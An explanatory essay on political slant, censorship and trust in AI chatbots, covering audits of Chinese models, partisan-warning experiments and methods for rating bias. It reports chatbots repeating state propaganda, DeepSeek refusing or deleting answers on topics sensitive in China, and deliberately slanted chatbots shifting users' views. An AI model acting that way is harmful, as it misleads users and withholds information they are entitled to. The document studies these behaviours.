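A model's accuracy can be judged more objectively than its balance. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, tested five Chinese models in English and Mandarin. The models were most likely to repeat false claims about Taiwan's democratic processes and domestic affairs. They were better at debunking viral hoaxes, such as a video said to show Americans panic-buying Chinese televisions. Users therefore have much more reason to distrust these models about Taiwan than about viral hoaxes.

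Chatbots from American developers can also repeat Chinese propaganda. In another test, NewsGuard found that Microsoft's Copilot repeated a false claim that eight million Taiwanese had signed a petition to impeach their president. Copilot cited a site that a French government agency says is run by Chinese state media employees. Such failures seem to be the exception among popular chatbots. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots mostly pushed back against false narratives from foreign states, although the AI summaries in search engines did less well.

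### What Chinese models leave out, and why

Evidence of omission is more consistent. In the *Echoes of Power* test, ChatGPT answered all 50 questions, while DeepSeek refused six, including whether Taiwan belongs to China. Sometimes DeepSeek began to answer, but the website then deleted the text and offered to talk about math, coding or logic instead, which suggests that a filter on the website blocked an answer the model could give. When the researchers asked DeepSeek to compare its answers with ChatGPT's, it refused on six more questions, apparently because ChatGPT's wording had triggered the filter.

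Chinese law gives developers a strong reason to restrict what their models say. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion of state power, undermines national unity or harms the country's image. The rules apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China, but a company that sells one model everywhere may use the same restrictions abroad.

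In 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published a technical document that makes the requirements more specific. Developers should test a model on at least 500 questions it ought to refuse, and it should refuse at least 95 percent of them. They should also test it on at least 500 questions it ought to answer, including some about China's political system and history, and it should refuse no more than 5 percent. A developer therefore can't comply by blocking every question about Chinese politics. The model has to answer many of them in a way regulators will accept, so the rules can produce slanted answers as well as omissions.

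*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that from July to September 2025 DeepSeek refused only 2.5 percent of prompts in English and 2.7 percent in Chinese, but had a strong tendency to refuse topics that are sensitive in China. In English, these were more often freedom of speech and liberalism, and in Chinese, the persecution of intellectuals and suffering under communist rule. People who use DeepSeek for other subjects, such as recipes or programming, may never notice these refusals.

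A model can refuse a question on such a topic for reasons other than political censorship. In the same study, OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags potentially harmful text, also flagged sensitive Chinese topics more than any others, most often for violence. A filter that flags descriptions of killing could block a question about a massacre even if its developer had no political motive.

Comparing a model's responses to similar questions about different countries helps to distinguish censorship from general caution. In an example from *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), Qwen 2.5 refused a question that was politically sensitive in China but answered one that was sensitive in France. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares four Chinese and four American models more systematically, using political and non-political requests of similar harmfulness. If,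 for example, the Chinese models refused 50 percent of the political requests and 30 percent of the others, while the American models refused 35 and 30 percent, the gap would be 20 points for the Chinese models and 5 for the American ones. General caution couldn't explain the 15-point difference between those gaps.

Eight models is a small sample for this test. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight as Chinese, so even if the real grouping produced the largest difference of all, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 70. That would be statistically significant, but a single unusual model could easily make the result non-significant.

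Raters who look for slant can miss omissions. A refusal, for example, can help one side even though it contains no argument to rate. Mediaweek's *Chinese AI chatbots fail the pro China misinformation test* reports that Chinese chatbots would not correct a false story that Donald Trump backed unifying Taiwan with China.

### Who can read the conversation

Who can access a user's messages depends on where the messages go, which isn't always the developer's country. DeepSeek receives the messages people send through its own app, and China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work. But DeepSeek has also published its models' weights, the numbers a computer needs to run them. People can run the models on their own computers without sending their messages to DeepSeek, or use them through an American company that hosts them.

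Running DeepSeek's model elsewhere would also avoid any filter on the company's website, but not a slant the model had learned in training. An American who runs the model on a laptop may therefore have no reason to worry about Chinese access to the conversation, but still have reason to check what it writes about Taiwan. Users also can't tell from a balanced answer who stores their questions.

American law can also require American companies to hand over data. Whether American or Chinese access matters more depends on the user.

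### Telling the concerns apart

Distrust of a model on one of these grounds is not evidence of a problem on another. Knowing that officials can read DeepSeek conversations doesn't help a person judge whether its answer about school vouchers favors Republicans. Americans who rated DeepSeek's answers to domestic questions without knowing their source found them close to neutral, but their ratings don't show how it answers questions about Taiwan or where it stores data.

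State control might cause all three problems, so it is reasonable at first to suspect the others if you find one. But that suspicion should count for little once someone has examined the model's answers, and the audits show that slant varies greatly by topic even within the same model. People who transfer their distrust automatically will see slant in balanced answers from a Chinese model and may miss propaganda that an American model has picked up from the web.

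The DiscoveryAI experiment can't show whether a participant distrusted the model because they expected propaganda or because they expected spying. The human-like trust scale asked, for example, whether the model was likely to care about people's well-being, and a participant could have given a low rating for either reason. To separate them, an experiment would need to vary the country label independently of the model's answer and of what happens to the data, and ask about each concern directly.

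| Concern | What the researchers would vary | What participants would be asked |
|---|---|---|
| Slant | Whether the answer favors China, the United States or neither | Which side does the answer favor? |
| Omission | Whether the answer leaves out an important fact | Is anything important missing? |
| Access to data | Whether messages stay on the participant's computer or go to the developer | What would you be willing to type? |

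Each combination would appear under an American label for half the participants and a Chinese label for the other half. Some questions should be about Taiwan or trade, and others about subjects in which neither government has a stake. Participants should rate the answers before any debate, while they still remember the label clearly.

If labeling a model as Chinese makes people expect slant, they should rate a balanced answer as more pro-Chinese under that label, even when they know that their messages stay on their own computer. If they only fear surveillance, knowing this should make them as willing to confide in the Chinese model as in the American one, and the label shouldn't affect their ratings of the answer. If they expect censorship, they should report gaps in a complete answer.

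The experiment would need about 1,000 participants under each label to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect on perceived objectivity of 0.12 standard deviations, the size implied by Liu and colleagues' results. That is five times as many people as took part in the DiscoveryAI experiment. Testing whether the effect depends on the topic or on where the data goes would require even more participants.

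## What party labels and accusations of bias do to trust

People who learn only that a model is Chinese have to decide for themselves whether that makes it biased, while people who hear a model accused of bias are told that it is biased and against whom. For example, Donald Trump has often called AI "woke," and a Republican who believes this has a reason to distrust a chatbot before reading its answer.

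### Warning people before they talk to ChatGPT

The political scientists Matthew DiGiuseppe and Joshua Robison tested the effect of such accusations in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*. Their 2,144 American participants each held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4, then discussed it with ChatGPT (GPT-4.1) for three rounds. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to argue for the economists' view without making up evidence. They randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions before the conversation.

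| Condition | What participants read first | Loss of persuasion compared with no warning |
|---|---|---|
| No warning | Nothing | – |
| General warning | AI can have biases, which companies try to reduce | 0.02 standard deviations (not reliable) |
| Light party warning | ChatGPT's training text leans toward the other party's views | 0.18 standard deviations |
| Strong party warning | A similar text, plus the other party's ties to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman | 0.22 standard deviations |

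Agreement with the misconception fell by an average of 1.20 points without a warning, 0.93 points after the light party warning, and 0.86 points after the strong one. The light warning therefore cut persuasion by 23 percent (95 percent interval 9 to 35) and the strong one by 28 percent (16 to 40). The warnings also made complete changes of mind rarer. Without a warning, 34.4 percent of participants either gave up the belief entirely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22.1 percent after the strong warning.

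The general warning that AI can be biased made almost no difference, so it doesn't seem to be enough to make people resist the AI. They did resist when they read that the AI was biased against their own party. But the general warning was also milder and included some reassurance, which may partly explain its weaker effect.

The strong warning used only true statements and authentic photographs. Republicans read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, while Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. The warning could therefore use the same executive's record to make a case against ChatGPT to both parties. But it did only slightly better than the light warning, and the difference is well within the margin of error.

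After the conversation, participants said whether they thought ChatGPT leaned left or right. Both party warnings increased the share of Democrats and of Republicans who saw a bias against their own side. Without a warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to see such a bias, but with the warnings the two parties did not differ reliably. Some participants may just have been repeating what they had read a few minutes earlier.

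The strong warning also lowered participants' ratings of how persuasive ChatGPT had been (by 0.31 standard deviations), their support for politicians consulting AI about policy (0.24) and their willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their own opinions (0.20). Their general trust in chatbots fell by only 0.10. The accusation apparently damaged people's opinion of ChatGPT's arguments more than their trust in chatbots as a source of information.

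### Arguing back

People who distrust a source can stop paying attention to it, dismiss what it says, or argue with it. To find out which happened, DiGiuseppe and Robison counted the words participants wrote. They also had another model, GPT-5 mini, compare transcripts in pairs and judge which participant was more argumentative and, in a separate run, which was more dismissive. Participants who had read the strong warning wrote more and argued more. They showed little sign of disengaging or becoming more dismissive.

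Warnings that ChatGPT was biased made it less persuasive, whether or not the misconception it argued against fitted the participant's party. It could be sensible to argue more with a biased source, but less so when the source argues against its own leaning. Suppose a Democrat who believes that tax cuts pay for themselves reads that ChatGPT leans right, and ChatGPT then argues that tax cuts don't pay for themselves. A careful reasoner should find this more convincing than the same argument from a neutral source, because it is unexpected from a right-leaning one. That the warnings reduced persuasion even in such cases suggests that they also made people defensive, and didn't just give them information to weigh.

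The warnings' effect did not differ reliably between strong and weak partisans, or between people who intensely disliked the other party and people who didn't. It also didn't vary reliably with prior trust in AI or self-rated knowledge of the topic. But the study was designed to detect the main effect of the warnings, and could easily have missed moderate differences between subgroups.

### Why a party accusation worked and a country label didn't

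In the DiscoveryAI experiment, a chatbot persuaded Americans about equally whether its supposed developer was American or Chinese. The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain the contrast.

| | Party accusation | Country label |
|---|---|---|
| Cue | The chatbot leans against your party | The chatbot's developer is Chinese |
| Topics | Economic policy, including taxes and immigration | Surveillance and social media |
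| Measure of persuasion | Agreement with a belief economists reject, from 0 to 4 | Agreement with an opinion, on a 100-point scale |
| Participants per group | About 540 | 222 and 181 |
| Loss of persuasion | 0.18 to 0.22 standard deviations | None detected; 0.28 or more ruled out |

The last two rows suggest that the results may not conflict. The country experiment could not rule out effects as small as those of the two party warnings. By a simple calculation, an experiment of its size has only about a 60 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.22. A Chinese label could therefore have reduced persuasion almost as much as a party accusation without the researchers noticing. The comparison is rough, because a standard deviation may not mean the same thing on both scales.

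If the difference is real, the most likely cause is that the party warnings included an explicit claim of bias and the country label didn't. The topics may also have contributed, because taxes and immigration divide the American parties. Americans may also feel less hostile toward China than toward the other party, as Liu and colleagues suspected. All of this is conjecture, because no experiment has varied these factors separately. Researchers could test the effect of the explicit claim by telling some participants only that a chatbot is Chinese and others that its developer trained it to favor the Chinese government, then having both groups discuss Taiwan with it.

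It would also help to know how a party label affects trust without an accusation of bias, since the name of a chatbot with a politically prominent owner is almost a party label itself.

### Grok, Perplexity and the effect of a name

Users of the social network X can tag a chatbot under a post and ask whether the post is true. According to the news site Indicator, this question was the most common message sent to Grok in the six months after it joined X. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) analyzed 1,671,841 English-language fact-checking requests to Grok and its competitor Perplexity between February and September 2025. These made up 7.6 percent of all interactions with the two chatbots on X.

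People who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. Both chatbots were more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts, so leniency toward Republicans doesn't seem to explain their preference for Grok. The chatbots were also similar in quality. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0 percent of the time.

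Even so, the choice of chatbot could matter for a particular post. When Grok and Perplexity rated the same post, they agreed only 52.6 percent of the time, and in 13.6 percent of cases one rated the claim true and the other rated it false. A Republican who asks Grok and a Democrat who asks Perplexity can easily get different answers about whether the same claim is true.

In a survey experiment by the same researchers with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks from the chatbots made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. When participants could see which model had written the fact-check, their reactions to Grok split along party lines, but their reactions to Perplexity didn't. This suggests that the name caused the split. Grok's owner, Elon Musk, is a well-known ally of Trump, while most people probably couldn't say who runs Perplexity.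 If that is the explanation, a brand name divides people only once they associate it with a party.

An AI without partisan associations might even have an advantage over human fact-checkers. LSE USAPP's *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans’ engagement* (2025) describes an experiment with simulated social media posts in which fact-checks, especially those from AI, reduced Republicans' engagement.

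### Choosing a chatbot by party

Party differences in which chatbots people use also appear outside X. In a survey of campaign professionals described in Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use*, Democrats favored Claude, Republicans favored ChatGPT, and Grok's users were nearly all Republicans. People who work on campaigns are far more partisan than most users, and they may choose the chatbots that their colleagues or their party's vendors use.

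An experiment with more ordinary participants suggests that many people will choose a chatbot on their own side if they can identify one. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Models*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) gave 293 Americans a choice of two fact-checking chatbots, both running on GPT-5.1. One searched left-leaning news sites and had instructions to reflect liberal principles, and the other searched right-leaning sites and had instructions to reflect conservative ones. Participants saw only examples of the outlets each chatbot would use, such as *The Guardian* and MSNBC or Fox News and Breitbart. Among liberals, 88.8 percent chose the left-leaning chatbot, as did 75.4 percent of moderates, while 64.2 percent of conservatives chose the right-leaning one.

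More than a third of conservatives chose the chatbot that relied on left-leaning outlets. They may have thought those outlets more reliable, or wanted to know what the other side was reading.

This kind of sorting could limit a chatbot's influence more than warnings do. In the ChatGPT experiment, participants had to talk to the chatbot regardless of what they had read about it, and it kept most of its persuasive effect. Outside an experiment, someone who believes ChatGPT is hostile to their party can use something else, in which case ChatGPT cannot persuade them.

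### Biased chatbots that still persuade

Chatbots from the other side still influence the people who use them. In another experiment, He and colleagues had 412 people rate their trust in political headlines on a five-point scale, then check half the headlines with each chatbot. Most participants could tell which way the chatbots leaned. Trust in a true headline rose by an average of 0.93 points after a chatbot correctly confirmed it, and trust in a false headline fell by 0.78 after a chatbot correctly rejected it.

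The chatbot's perceived politics made little difference to these changes. The main exception was true headlines that conflicted with participants' politics. A chatbot that seemed far from a participant's views raised trust in those headlines less than one that seemed moderate. The researchers found no such pattern for false headlines.

Participants also believed the chatbots when the chatbots were wrong. After a chatbot mistakenly called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 points, about as much as a correct confirmation would have raised it. Mistakes were fairly uncommon, partly because both chatbots had to cite a fact-checking site such as Snopes where possible. The chatbots therefore differed more in their sources and framing than in their verdicts, and participants might have resisted a chatbot that slanted its verdicts too.

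*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats did two tasks with advice from a chatbot. Each participant used a version of GPT-3.5 with liberal, conservative or neutral instructions, and didn't know that it might be biased.

In one task, participants acted as a mayor dividing leftover funds among four areas. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the chatbot and then submitted a final version. The table shows how the budgets changed, in percentage points, when the chatbot's politics opposed the participant's.

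| Area | Democrats with the conservative chatbot | Republicans with the liberal chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Both groups moved in the direction of the chatbot's bias in every area. Not all of these changes differed reliably from those of people who used the neutral chatbot, but both parties' changes for education did, as did the Democrats' increase for veterans and the Republicans' cut to public safety.

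The other task asked for opinions on obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than a standard marriage. On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats became more favorable after talking to the conservative chatbot, and Republicans became less favorable after talking to the liberal one. The liberal chatbot had no additional effect on topics that liberals usually support, possibly because the neutral chatbot had already moved people in that direction. People hold weak opinions on topics they have barely heard of, so the results may not apply to abortion or gun control.

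### Noticing bias and resisting it

At the end, 54 percent of the people in each party who had used a biased chatbot said it was probably or definitely biased. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in how much the chatbots influenced these people and those who hadn't noticed the bias. That seems to contradict the ChatGPT experiment, in which people who read about a bias resisted more.

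The simplest explanation is that the earlier experiment was too small to show a difference. Only about 94 people in each party had used a biased chatbot, and roughly half of them noticed the bias. A comparison between groups of that size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more, nearly three times the effect of the strong warning about ChatGPT. The researchers also couldn't randomly assign people to notice the bias, so those who noticed may have differed in other ways. The result is therefore only weak evidence that noticing bias offers no protection, although the people who noticed were clearly still influenced.

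Timing may also matter. A warning puts people on guard before they hear any arguments, but someone who notices a bias halfway through a conversation may already have accepted some of them. A small experiment could test the effect of timing by giving the same warning to some people before the conversation and to others after it. A person can also notice that a chatbot favors police spending without thinking that it opposes their party or gives bad advice.

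Knowing about AI might reduce a chatbot's influence on people more than noticing its bias does. Democrats who said they knew more about AI than most people were less affected by the chatbots on one type of topic, but the evidence was weak, and the researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis for further work.

### What people tell pollsters

Polls show that Republicans trust AI more than Democrats do, even though they see more left-wing slant in AI models. The Center Square's *Poll* (2026) reports a June survey of 2,585 voters on trust in AI for accurate and unbiased political information. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults on confidence in AI companies. Verasight's *Views on AI in elections* (2026) reports a March survey of 1,000 adults on using chatbots to choose a candidate.

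| Poll | Response | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Center Square | Trust AI for accurate, unbiased political information | 39% | 34% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | Not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 53% | 65% |
| Verasight | Not comfortable using a chatbot to help choose a candidate | 59% | 63% |

The Center Square describes the people in the first row as trusting AI "a great deal," but the figures probably include those who trust it somewhat, since 57 percent of all voters said they trust it not very much or not at all. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), Republicans were also more likely than Democrats to trust AI, although most people in both parties didn't trust it. In a later YouGov (2026) poll, 32 percent of Americans said they trust AI to make unbiased decisions, while 56 percent said they don't.

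The parties differ little on questions about chatbots and political information, and more on the question about companies. The gap over companies is recent, as Pew found no meaningful difference between the parties in confidence in AI companies in 2024. Axios (2026) reports a similar change in an annual poll of corporate reputations, where OpenAI's score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and is now 12 points higher. The gap for Anthropic, which clashed with the Trump administration over the use of its models for surveillance and weapons, is only 1 point.

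These changes probably have more to do with who is in power than with what chatbots write. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of Republicans with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI fell from 70 to 61 percent, while among Democrats it rose from 54 to 74 percent. Trump has embraced the AI industry, and people may judge the industry partly by its political allies. A Republican can therefore think ChatGPT's answers lean left and still approve of OpenAI, and a Democrat who dislikes OpenAI may have no complaint about the answers.

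Stated trust also doesn't reliably predict what people do. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* found that only 7 percent of Americans have a great deal or quite a bit of trust in chatbots for information about the government, the lowest of 15 sources. Yet the share who use chatbots for this at least once a day rose from 6 percent in 2024 to 11 percent in 2026. At work, Democrats are more likely than Republicans to use AI frequently (30.1 versus 25 percent in early 2026), despite trusting it less. *The Politics of AI* attributes this gap to education and occupation, since the gap is no longer statistically significant once the researchers account for education.

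Someone can therefore think a chatbot is biased, tell a pollster that they don't trust it, and still change their mind after talking to it. ChatGPT kept 72 percent of its persuasive effect even after the strong warning. Measuring how much a chatbot influences people requires comparing their opinions before and after they use it, because asking whether they trust it won't reveal this.

Even when distrust reduces a chatbot's influence, the result isn't always good. ChatGPT was arguing for the consensus among economists, so the people who resisted it mostly kept beliefs that economists think are false. But the people who believed a mistaken fact-check would have been better off with more distrust. An accusation of bias can't help people tell these cases apart unless it includes some information about which answers are wrong.

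## Whether judgments of bias can be made reliable

An accusation of bias is easier to assess when it rests on ratings that other people could repeat. These ratings should be reliable, meaning that different raters, or the same rater on different days, score the same response similarly. They should also be valid, meaning that they measure slant rather than, say, how much the rater likes the response.

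Ratings can be reliable without being valid. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) had three AI models rate the politics of other models' answers from −100 (completely right-leaning) to +100 (completely left-leaning). The judges agreed closely, including on a text meant to be balanced, which they scored +15.5 on average. Their agreement doesn't show whether all three mistake balance for a left lean or the text really leaned left.

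### How closely people agree

Researchers often measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Two people who independently rated 95 English passages for *Clash of Languages* reached 0.60. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), two experts reached 0.72 on whether an answer was neutral and 0.65 on which way it leaned, just below the 0.67 the researchers considered acceptable. The experts judged direction only for answers that had failed the neutrality check, and they chose from three options, which made it harder to agree.

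Averaging several raters helps. If one rater's reliability is *r*, a standard formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters as

*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the correlation between individual raters (*r*) is 0.60, the Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of five raters' average at about 0.88. But the formula assumes that raters make independent errors. Five Republicans who all see an answer as further left than Democrats do will agree closely with each other, and if their shared view is an error, averaging their ratings won't remove it.

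### Hiding the source

Blinding keeps raters from reacting to the name of a model or company, but only if the answer itself doesn't reveal the name. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that when two Claude models discussed news about Anthropic, they sometimes mentioned that the company had made them. Researchers would have to delete such remarks before showing the answers to raters.

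*Poli-Bias* used an AI judge to score how unequally models treated the two countries in each pair of legal scenarios. The judge might have had its own views about countries such as Russia or Israel, so the researchers had it score some pairs again with the country names masked. The scores barely changed and the models kept the same ranking, so the judge's views of the countries can't explain much of the result.

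Blinding doesn't remove the raters' politics. Suppose Democrats and Republicans rate blinded answers from two models, X and Y, on a scale from −3 (favors Democrats) to +3 (favors Republicans), and their average ratings are as follows:

| Model | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| X | −0.4 | −1.6 |
| Y | +0.4 | −0.8 |

Both groups rate X 0.8 points to the left of Y, so the comparison between the models is reliable. But Republicans rate each model 1.2 points further left than Democrats do. This constant difference can produce what looks like either form of the hostile media effect, depending on where a model's text falls on the scale. It looks like the relative effect for X, which both groups see as leaning left, and like the original effect for Y, which Republicans see as leaning left and Democrats as leaning right.

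The table also doesn't show which rating should count as neutral. If the Democrats' ratings are right, the models lean in opposite directions, and if the Republicans' are right, both lean left.

### Comparing answers in pairs

Researchers can ask raters which of two answers favors Democrats more, instead of asking for a number. In the example, both groups would usually pick X. Each group shifts all its ratings toward one side by a constant amount, called the rater offset. The offset shifts both ratings equally, so it doesn't affect which answer the group picks.

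The Bradley–Terry formula turns such choices into scores. If *d* is X's score minus Y's, the probability that a rater picks X is

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*d*))

where exp(−*d*) means the number *e* raised to the power −*d*. If raters pick X 75 percent of the time, *d* is about 1.1. A researcher can find scores for dozens of models by choosing the ones that best fit all the comparisons, even if no rater has seen every model.

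The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 5 to every model's score would not change the predicted choices. Researchers therefore can't tell from the data which score is neutral. They usually set the average score to zero, which makes the middle depend on which models they included. If they added several models further left than X and Y, both would seem to move right even though their answers had stayed the same.

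Some raters are also better than others at noticing small differences. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) adapts the formula by multiplying *d* by a number for each judge's sensitivity. When an average judge picks X 75 percent of the time, one with a sensitivity of 2 would pick it 90 percent of the time, and one with a sensitivity of 0.5 only 63 percent. The paper ranks models by quality, but the same mathematics applies to slant. In its simulations, treating all judges as equally sensitive produced confidence intervals that missed the true scores too often, and more data made this worse.

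Weighting judges this way is risky when the subject is politics. The method estimates each judge's sensitivity from how well their choices fit the overall ranking. If most of the panel shares a blind spot, a judge who doesn't share it may look unreliable and count for less.

### Balancing the panel

Researchers who want ratings on a scale can recruit equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, so that the result doesn't depend on who happened to sign up. In the example, a balanced panel gives X an average of −1.0 and Y an average of −0.2. A panel that was 70 percent Democratic would give −0.76 and +0.04, so Y would seem to lean very slightly right.

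The average rating from a balanced panel is accurate only if Republicans and Democrats shift their ratings by equal amounts in opposite directions, and there is no particular reason to expect that. If Republicans shift theirs further, the average will be too far left, however many people take part.

Some evidence suggests that balanced panels can judge accuracy. *Birdwatch* (Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) cites a study in which small, politically balanced groups rated the accuracy of headlines. Their ratings predicted whether most professional fact-checkers would call a headline true. The fact-checkers provided an outside standard for judging accuracy ratings, but there is no equivalent for ratings of slant that both parties accept.

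Panels can also become lopsided if people choose what to rate. Wojcik and colleagues describe research showing that contributors to Birdwatch, an early version of X's Community Notes, tended to rate posts from the opposing political perspective. If people chose which AI answers to rate, answers that seemed left-leaning might get mostly Republican raters. Assigning answers to raters at random avoids this.

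### Agreeing on a zero point

An anchor text is a text that people have accepted as balanced and that every rater judges along with the models' answers. Suppose that Democrats rate the anchor +0.5 and Republicans rate it −0.7. If it really is balanced, these ratings are the two groups' offsets, and subtracting them gives the corrected positions:

| Model | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| X | −0.4 − 0.5 = −0.9 | −1.6 + 0.7 = −0.9 |
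| Y | +0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 | −0.8 + 0.7 = −0.1 |

The groups now agree on both models. It is tempting to conclude that X leans left and Y is almost neutral, but the groups would have agreed just as well with a different anchor. Suppose that someone with a different idea of balance had chosen the text:

| Who chose the anchor | Democrats' rating of it | Republicans' rating of it | Corrected X | Corrected Y |
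|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original group | +0.5 | −0.7 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| People who place the middle further right | +1.1 | −0.1 | −1.5 | −0.7 |
| People who place the middle further left | −0.1 | −1.3 | −0.3 | +0.5 |

With each anchor, Democrats and Republicans agree perfectly after the correction, and X is 0.8 points to the left of Y. But Y's corrected score can be left-leaning, almost neutral or right-leaning, depending on who certified the anchor. The agreement therefore isn't evidence that the anchor was the right text to use.

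A commission with members from both parties could choose the anchor, but this may be difficult. In the example, Democrats think the original anchor favors Republicans and Republicans think it favors Democrats, so the commission's members would have to certify a text that their own voters consider slanted against their party.

The *PoliticsBench* results show how much the choice of anchor can matter. Seven of the eight models that Khetan and Khetan tested had average scores between about +25 and +39, while Grok's was −8. Their control text scored +15.5. If that text is accepted as balanced and its score is subtracted from the others, the seven models move to between +9 and +23, and Grok moves to −23. The models stay in the same order, but Grok, which was the closest to zero, is now about as far from it as the most left-leaning model. A single control text is a weak basis for such a large correction,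 so researchers should use several.

Another option is to compare a model's answer with one example from each side. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), an AI judge gets a left-wing and a right-wing response to the same request and places the model's answer on a five-point scale relative to them. People may find it easier to agree that a text is left-wing than that it is balanced. But the midpoint is neutral only if the two texts are equally far from the center, so someone still has to judge where the center is.

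### Raters who stretch the scale

Subtracting an offset doesn't correct for raters who use more of the scale than others. Suppose one rater gives X −2.3, Y −0.7 and the original anchor −0.5. Subtracting the anchor's rating leaves −1.8 for X and −0.2 for Y, twice the −0.9 and −0.1 that the other raters' answers produce.

The political scientists John Aldrich and Richard McKelvey developed a method that corrects both kinds of distortion in surveys where people place politicians on a left-right scale. Swatton (2023), in *Collected Notes on Aldrich-Mckelevey Scaling*, gives the model, which in words is

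*c* + *w* × rating = true position + error

Each rater has their own *c*, which corrects a shift, and *w*, which corrects stretching. For the rater in the example, a *w* of 0.5 and a *c* of 0.25 give −0.9 for X, −0.1 for Y and 0 for the anchor, the same scores as for everyone else.

Raters have to judge at least three texts for this to work. With only two, a suitable shift and stretch can usually make a rater's answers fit any two positions, so the data can't determine which positions are correct. Swatton warns that a common software package will still return a meaningless answer. The method also sets the average position to zero by convention, so without an anchor, the middle depends on which texts are in the study, as it does with the Bradley–Terry formula.

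A more serious objection to removing raters' differences like this is that they may reflect real differences in perception. Aldrich and McKelvey assumed that everyone perceives a politician the same way and that people differ only in how they use the scale. Jessee (2020) tested this assumption in *Estimating Individuals’ Political Perceptions While Adjusting for Differential Item Functioning*, using anchoring vignettes, short descriptions that all respondents place on the same scale. Most of the variation in Americans' ratings came from real differences in perception. Democrats and Republicans saw Republican politicians similarly but disagreed strongly about Democratic politicians and the Supreme Court.

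A constant offset can't produce that pattern, because it would shift ratings of Republican politicians as much as ratings of Democratic ones. If people see AI models similarly, a single correction will make the parties' ratings agree for some models but not for others. For example, if Republicans had rated X −2.2 instead of −1.6, their corrected rating would be −1.5, while the Democrats' would still be −0.9. Researchers should report the remaining 0.6 points as a disagreement about X, since averaging the two ratings would hide it.

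Experts may need less correction. Leslie, Polk and colleagues (2023) used vignettes and a version of Aldrich–McKelvey scaling to check whether experts from Europe, Latin America, Australia, Israel and the United States placed parties comparably on the economic left-right scale. They found no important systematic biases. But partisans who distrust experts have little reason to accept their ratings of a chatbot, even if the experts agree with one another.

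### Rewarding agreement between opposing camps

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on the social network X, measures how much approval a text gets from people who usually disagree. Users write notes that correct or add context to posts, and other users rate how helpful the notes are. As Wojcik and colleagues explain, the algorithm predicts each person's rating of each note with the equation

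predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ · *f*ₙ

The terms have the following meanings:

- *μ* is the general tendency of raters to call notes helpful.
- *i*ᵤ is how lenient this rater is, which is a kind of rater offset.
- *i*ₙ is how helpful the note is, apart from the other terms.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides.

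The algorithm infers raters' viewpoints from which notes they rate alike, without labels identifying them as liberal or conservative. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) reports that a note counts as helpful when its score, *i*ₙ, is at least 0.40 and as not helpful when the score is −0.08 or lower.

A simplified example shows why this differs from taking an average. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0. Suppose *μ* is 0.5, all raters are equally lenient, and raters have a viewpoint of +0.5 if they are on the right and −0.5 if they are on the left. Note P appeals to the right, while note Q appeals equally to both sides.

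| Note | *i*ₙ | *f*ₙ | Predicted rating, left | Predicted rating, right | Average if 90% of raters are on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Q | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

An ordinary average would put P slightly ahead, but only Q reaches the threshold. The algorithm also penalizes large values of *i*ₙ more heavily than large values of *f*ₙ, so it tends to attribute support to shared viewpoints. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) points out that another positive rating from a like-minded person can therefore lower a note's score.

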